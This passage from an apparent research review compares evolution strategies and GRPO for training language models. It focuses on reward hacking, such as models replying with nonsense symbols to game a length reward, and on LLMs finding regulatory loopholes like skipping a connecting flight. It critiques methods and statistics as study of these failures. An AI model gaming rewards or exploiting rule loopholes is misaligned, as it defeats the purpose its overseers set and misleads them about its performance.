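| ES, $\sigma = 0.001$ | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
| ES, $\sigma = 0.0015$ | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

Qiu and colleagues left the gamed models out of these averages, so the first two rows describe only the GRPO models that did not write nonsense. This weakens their argument that ES avoided gaming while earning about as much reward as GRPO did with little or no penalty, because the GRPO models in that comparison had not gamed the reward either.

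The models that gamed the reward may have scored much higher. On the scale in the table, a reward of 0.889 means answers were 222 characters off on average. Most rewards were close to 1, so a minority of long answers probably caused most of this error. A model that answered all eight test questions with a single arbitrary symbol would be less than two characters off on average and score 0.999. None of the ES models came close to that score, and an exploit can appear late in training, as the Q\*bert scoring bug did.

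The table also doesn't give the number of gamed models, so we can't calculate a rate for GRPO from it. For ES, no gaming in four runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 60%. Pooling the three noise levels gives no gaming in twelve runs, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 26%.

The exploit was also unusually mild. Replying to each training question with a single symbol scores 0.99975, and the shortest correct answers score 1. The exploit therefore earns no more reward than answering correctly, whereas the boat's circling in CoastRunners scored higher than the intended behaviour. The experiment tests which of two almost equally rewarded habits each method acquires, not whether ES would resist an exploit that earned more than the intended behaviour.

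A penalty weight of 0.0167 was enough to stop the gaming in these runs, and a reward that checked the answer as well as its length would have removed the loophole for both methods.

### Testing the explanation

Qiu and colleagues blame the random choice of tokens in GRPO and credit the averaging over altered models in ES. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment can't separate them because ES and GRPO differed in both respects.

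Two more experiments would help show whether token noise causes the nonsense. In the first, the altered copies in ES would sample their tokens at random instead of always choosing the most likely one. If nonsense then appeared, token noise would be the probable cause. In the second, GRPO would train at a lower temperature, which makes the model pick less likely tokens less often. If the nonsense disappeared, that would also point to token noise.

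The token-noise explanation fits the conciseness task particularly well because a single token is enough for a full exploit. Replacing the tests in a coding task, as the models trained by Deng and colleagues learned to do, takes many coordinated tokens. ES might have no advantage there, or a different one.

The conciseness result supports, at most, a claim about one kind of exploit in one model, but Qiu and colleagues' claim has become broader since they first published their results in September 2025. In the February 2026 version, they call ES "inherently less susceptible" to reward hacking than reinforcement learning, and their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, also lists reduced susceptibility among ES's advantages. However, OpenAI-ES, the algorithm on which they based theirs, produced the robots that collected a bonus for standing still.

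### Staying close to the starting model

A simpler explanation is that ES changes the model's behaviour less. The forum post *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies* attributes the reduced hacking to this, saying that ES "naturally stays close to the original model". The original model answers in words, so a model close to it is unlikely to write strings of symbols.

The table supports this only in part. ES with the lower noise level had a much smaller KL divergence than any of the GRPO settings. With the higher noise level, its divergence was 0.813, close to the 0.861 of the unpenalised GRPO models that remained in the table. The GRPO setting with the largest divergence, 1.591, didn't produce nonsense. However, GRPO's divergences varied widely between runs, and those of the gamed models are missing, so the true relation could be stronger than it appears.

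Hoy and colleagues measured this drift more fairly, with no KL penalty on either method. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on four tasks in succession. After the first, an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, the KL divergence on that task was 0.21 for ES and 0.38 for GRPO, consistent with Qiu and colleagues' findings. But ES also changed the model's behaviour on tasks it was not training on. For example, training on mathematics shifted the model's answers to chemistry questions by 0.62 under ES and by 0.01 under GRPO.

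Across three repetitions, models trained with ES drifted on average 53% as much on other tasks as on the trained task, compared with 23% for GRPO. The ES figure varied widely, with a standard deviation of 41 percentage points. Hoy and colleagues conclude that the KL advantage of ES is "not universal".

Some of the drift harmed performance. After all four tasks, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% under ES but risen to 78.3% under GRPO. On a test of following instructions, however, the ES model gained 2.2 points and the GRPO model lost 1.3. The ES model kept its earlier skills fairly well with 100 iterations per task but lost much more with 300.

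*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger loss in a smaller model. The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on Countdown and tested it repeatedly on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a text. Under ES, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 iterations, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, ending about 10% below its best, and the KL divergence kept rising. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable, although GRPO's small KL penalty gave it some protection that ES lacked.

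Forgetting is not specification gaming, because losing the ability to complete a text doesn't raise a Countdown score. But it undermines the idea that ES is safe because it leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Qiu and colleagues expect models trained with ES to be less likely to lose the starting model's ethical guardrails. The forgetting results are a reason to test this directly, since neither training on arithmetic nor training for brevity rewards a model for keeping its guardrails.

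Staying close to the starting model also helps only if that model behaves well. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies GRPO-type training with a reward that accepts some hacked answers along with the correct ones. A KL penalty keeps the model close to its initial mix of honest and hacked answers. In one setting, training without the penalty suppressed hacking, but raising the penalty weight to 0.3 removed this benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. If ES does keep a model close to its starting point, the same caution applies to it.

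The implementation of GRPO could matter as much as the choice between GRPO and ES. When Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Countdown, one implementation of GRPO reached 14% accuracy, another reached 28%, and ES reached 37%. Abdi and colleagues used the same model and a slightly improved version of Qiu and colleagues' ES code, and got 56% for GRPO and 53% for ES. The two groups used different prompts and settings, so their accuracies are not directly comparable, but the ranking of the two methods reversed. A result about specification gaming from one implementation may likewise not hold for another.

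These later studies measure accuracy and drift and don't repeat the conciseness test. Another comparison with GRPO, *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, finds that ES needs a smaller population when the model is larger. A smaller population reduces the compute ES needs, but it also leaves more to chance whether an update includes a rare exploit.

### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

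Comparing training methods by KL divergence was already difficult before the work on ES. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared PPO with best-of-n selection, which returns the highest-scoring of $n$ answers from an unchanged model, to find out how far each method could push a learned reward before the answers got worse.

Best-of-n sampling selects the highest-scoring of n answers, but it involves no evolution. A genetic algorithm would copy the winning answer or network, alter the copies and score them in turn. Best-of-n stops after the first round and leaves the model unchanged, so no improvement carries over to the next question.

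Real human judgements would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues let a large "gold" reward model stand in for them. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, optimised answers against these proxies, and checked the result with the gold model. The gold score typically rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score followed

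$$R_{\text{bo}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bo}n} - \beta_{\text{bo}n}\,d)
\quad\text{and}\quad
R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes how quickly the answers improve at first, and $\beta$ how quickly exploitation of the proxy cancels the improvement. (This $\beta$ is not the weight of a KL penalty.) Setting the derivatives to zero gives a peak at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-n and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. As an invented example, best-of-n with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ peaks at $d = 2.5$, a KL divergence of 6.25. The standard formula for the divergence of best-of-n,

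$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

puts this peak at about 1,400 answers. Choosing from a larger number would make the chosen answer worse by the gold standard.

PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to over-optimise them, but this doesn't make it safer. Gao and colleagues found the two methods much more alike when they compared them at equal proxy scores. They warned that KL divergence is a poor measure of how much optimisation has taken place. A policy can raise the divergence by changing in ways that are unrelated to the reward and exploit nothing, while a small, well-aimed change can exploit a great deal.

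That warning applies especially to ES, because much of its movement in weight space is a random walk. This drift may change behaviour on chemistry questions without moving the model any closer to an exploit in arithmetic. A low divergence is equally ambiguous. A comparison of ES and GRPO should measure the intended behaviour at equal reward and include the runs that gamed the reward.

Later work qualified the 2022 results. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) scored answers conservatively with several reward models. This practically eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-n, and also in PPO with a small KL penalty. The curves therefore depend on the reward as well as on the method that optimises it. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the standard formula for the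 KL divergence of best-of-n is only an upper bound. The true divergence can be much smaller, for instance when the model has only a few likely answers.

### Finding loopholes in regulations

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) compares reinforcement learning, best-of-n and an evolutionary search on the same tasks. The researchers built 72 simulated settings in which a language model reads a set of rules and a scoring scheme and proposes a strategy. In one, a traveller earns a point for every dollar saved on air fares and 50 points for arriving. One of the trained model's suggestions was to buy a cheaper ticket to a more distant city, bring only carry-on luggage and get off at the connection.

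Thirty-two of the settings reconstruct real regulations as they stood before the authorities closed known loopholes. Another 20 are synthetic, with loopholes planted by the researchers, and the last 20 retell the synthetic ones in invented worlds. A second language model worked out the consequences of each strategy and scored them. After a strategy exploited a loophole, the system added a rule against it, so further progress required a different one.

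Each method could try 60 strategies per setting. The reinforcement learner was a model with 30 billion parameters, trained for ten rounds with a variant of GRPO and no KL penalty. Best-of-n drew all 60 strategies at once from the untrained model, without showing it the added rules. Iterative prompting showed the untrained model the growing list of rules but never changed its weights.

The evolutionary method also left the weights unchanged. It adapted EvoPrompt, a system for evolving the instructions given to a language model, to evolve the strategies themselves. The algorithm picked two high-scoring strategies, asked a language model to combine them and then alter the result, and kept the best texts. A language model was the source of mutations, as in AlphaEvolve, and the method evolved an answer instead of a policy.

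Liu and colleagues measured recall, the share of known loopholes that at least one of a method's strategies exploited.

| Method | Historical rules | Synthetic rules | Fictional rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| Evolution of strategies | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Best-of-n | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Iterative prompting | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |

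Reinforcement learning found the most loopholes in the historical rules, as many as evolution in the synthetic ones, and fewer than evolution in the fictional ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that real regulations have many interacting weaknesses, which favor a learner that keeps adapting after each loophole closes. The invented settings contain mostly planted loopholes, so the search runs out of new ones sooner.

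The table has no error bars, so these differences may be smaller than they look. When Liu and colleagues trained for longer in five of the historical settings, recall ranged from 30% to 80%, with a standard deviation of about 21 points. If recall varies as much elsewhere, the difference between two independent averages over 20 settings has a standard error of about 6.6 points. Evolution's 7.4-point lead on the fictional rules could then easily be due to chance. Reinforcement learning's 7.8-point lead on the 32 historical settings could be too, though that is less likely. Comparing the two methods setting by setting would be more precise.

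Best-of-n did about as well as evolution on the historical and fictional rules. It also supplied evolution's initial population, which may explain much of the similarity. Evolution clearly outperformed best-of-n only on the synthetic rules. Sampling alone could produce a good part of what might be credited to the evolutionary algorithm, as with the software repairs found by random search.

The two methods differed more consistently in the quality of their strategies. Of the reinforcement learner's strategies for the historical rules, 91% matched a known loophole, compared with 79% for evolution. A language model judge rated the evolved strategies more harmful but less feasible, with a feasibility score of 1.9 out of 4 compared with 2.8 for the reinforcement learner's. Liu and colleagues attribute the high harm ratings to implausible strategies that rely on invented details about the institutions.

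Recall doesn't measure how prone a model is to gaming. A model that used the same loophole in every answer would have low recall, even though it always gamed its score. The tasks also make it unclear what counts as gaming. The traveller's score rewards cheap flights, so skipping the connection gives the traveller what they wanted and defeats only the airline's purpose.

Further tests bear on the conciseness experiment. In three of the historical settings, Liu and colleagues varied the temperature during reinforcement learning. Average recall was 0.57 at a temperature of 0.3, 0.70 at the normal temperature of 1 and 0.80 at 1.5. This fits Qiu and colleagues' argument that random tokens help a model discover exploits, though the test covered only three settings. KL penalties with weights from 0.001 to 0.5 left recall between 0.67 and 0.73. The penalty that stopped nonsense symbols from appearing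 under GRPO thus had little effect on exploits written in ordinary prose, which the starting model could already produce.

Evolution produces a list of strategies for one set of rules, while reinforcement learning changes the model itself. When Liu and colleagues trained a model only on the historical rules and tested it on the other rules, its best saved version beat the models trained directly on those rules by more than 15 points. This result would put reinforcement learning ahead of evolution on both the synthetic and the fictional rules, though picking the best of several versions inflates it. Evolving the weights with ES, with the same reward and number of attempts, would show whether an evolved model acquires the same general skill.
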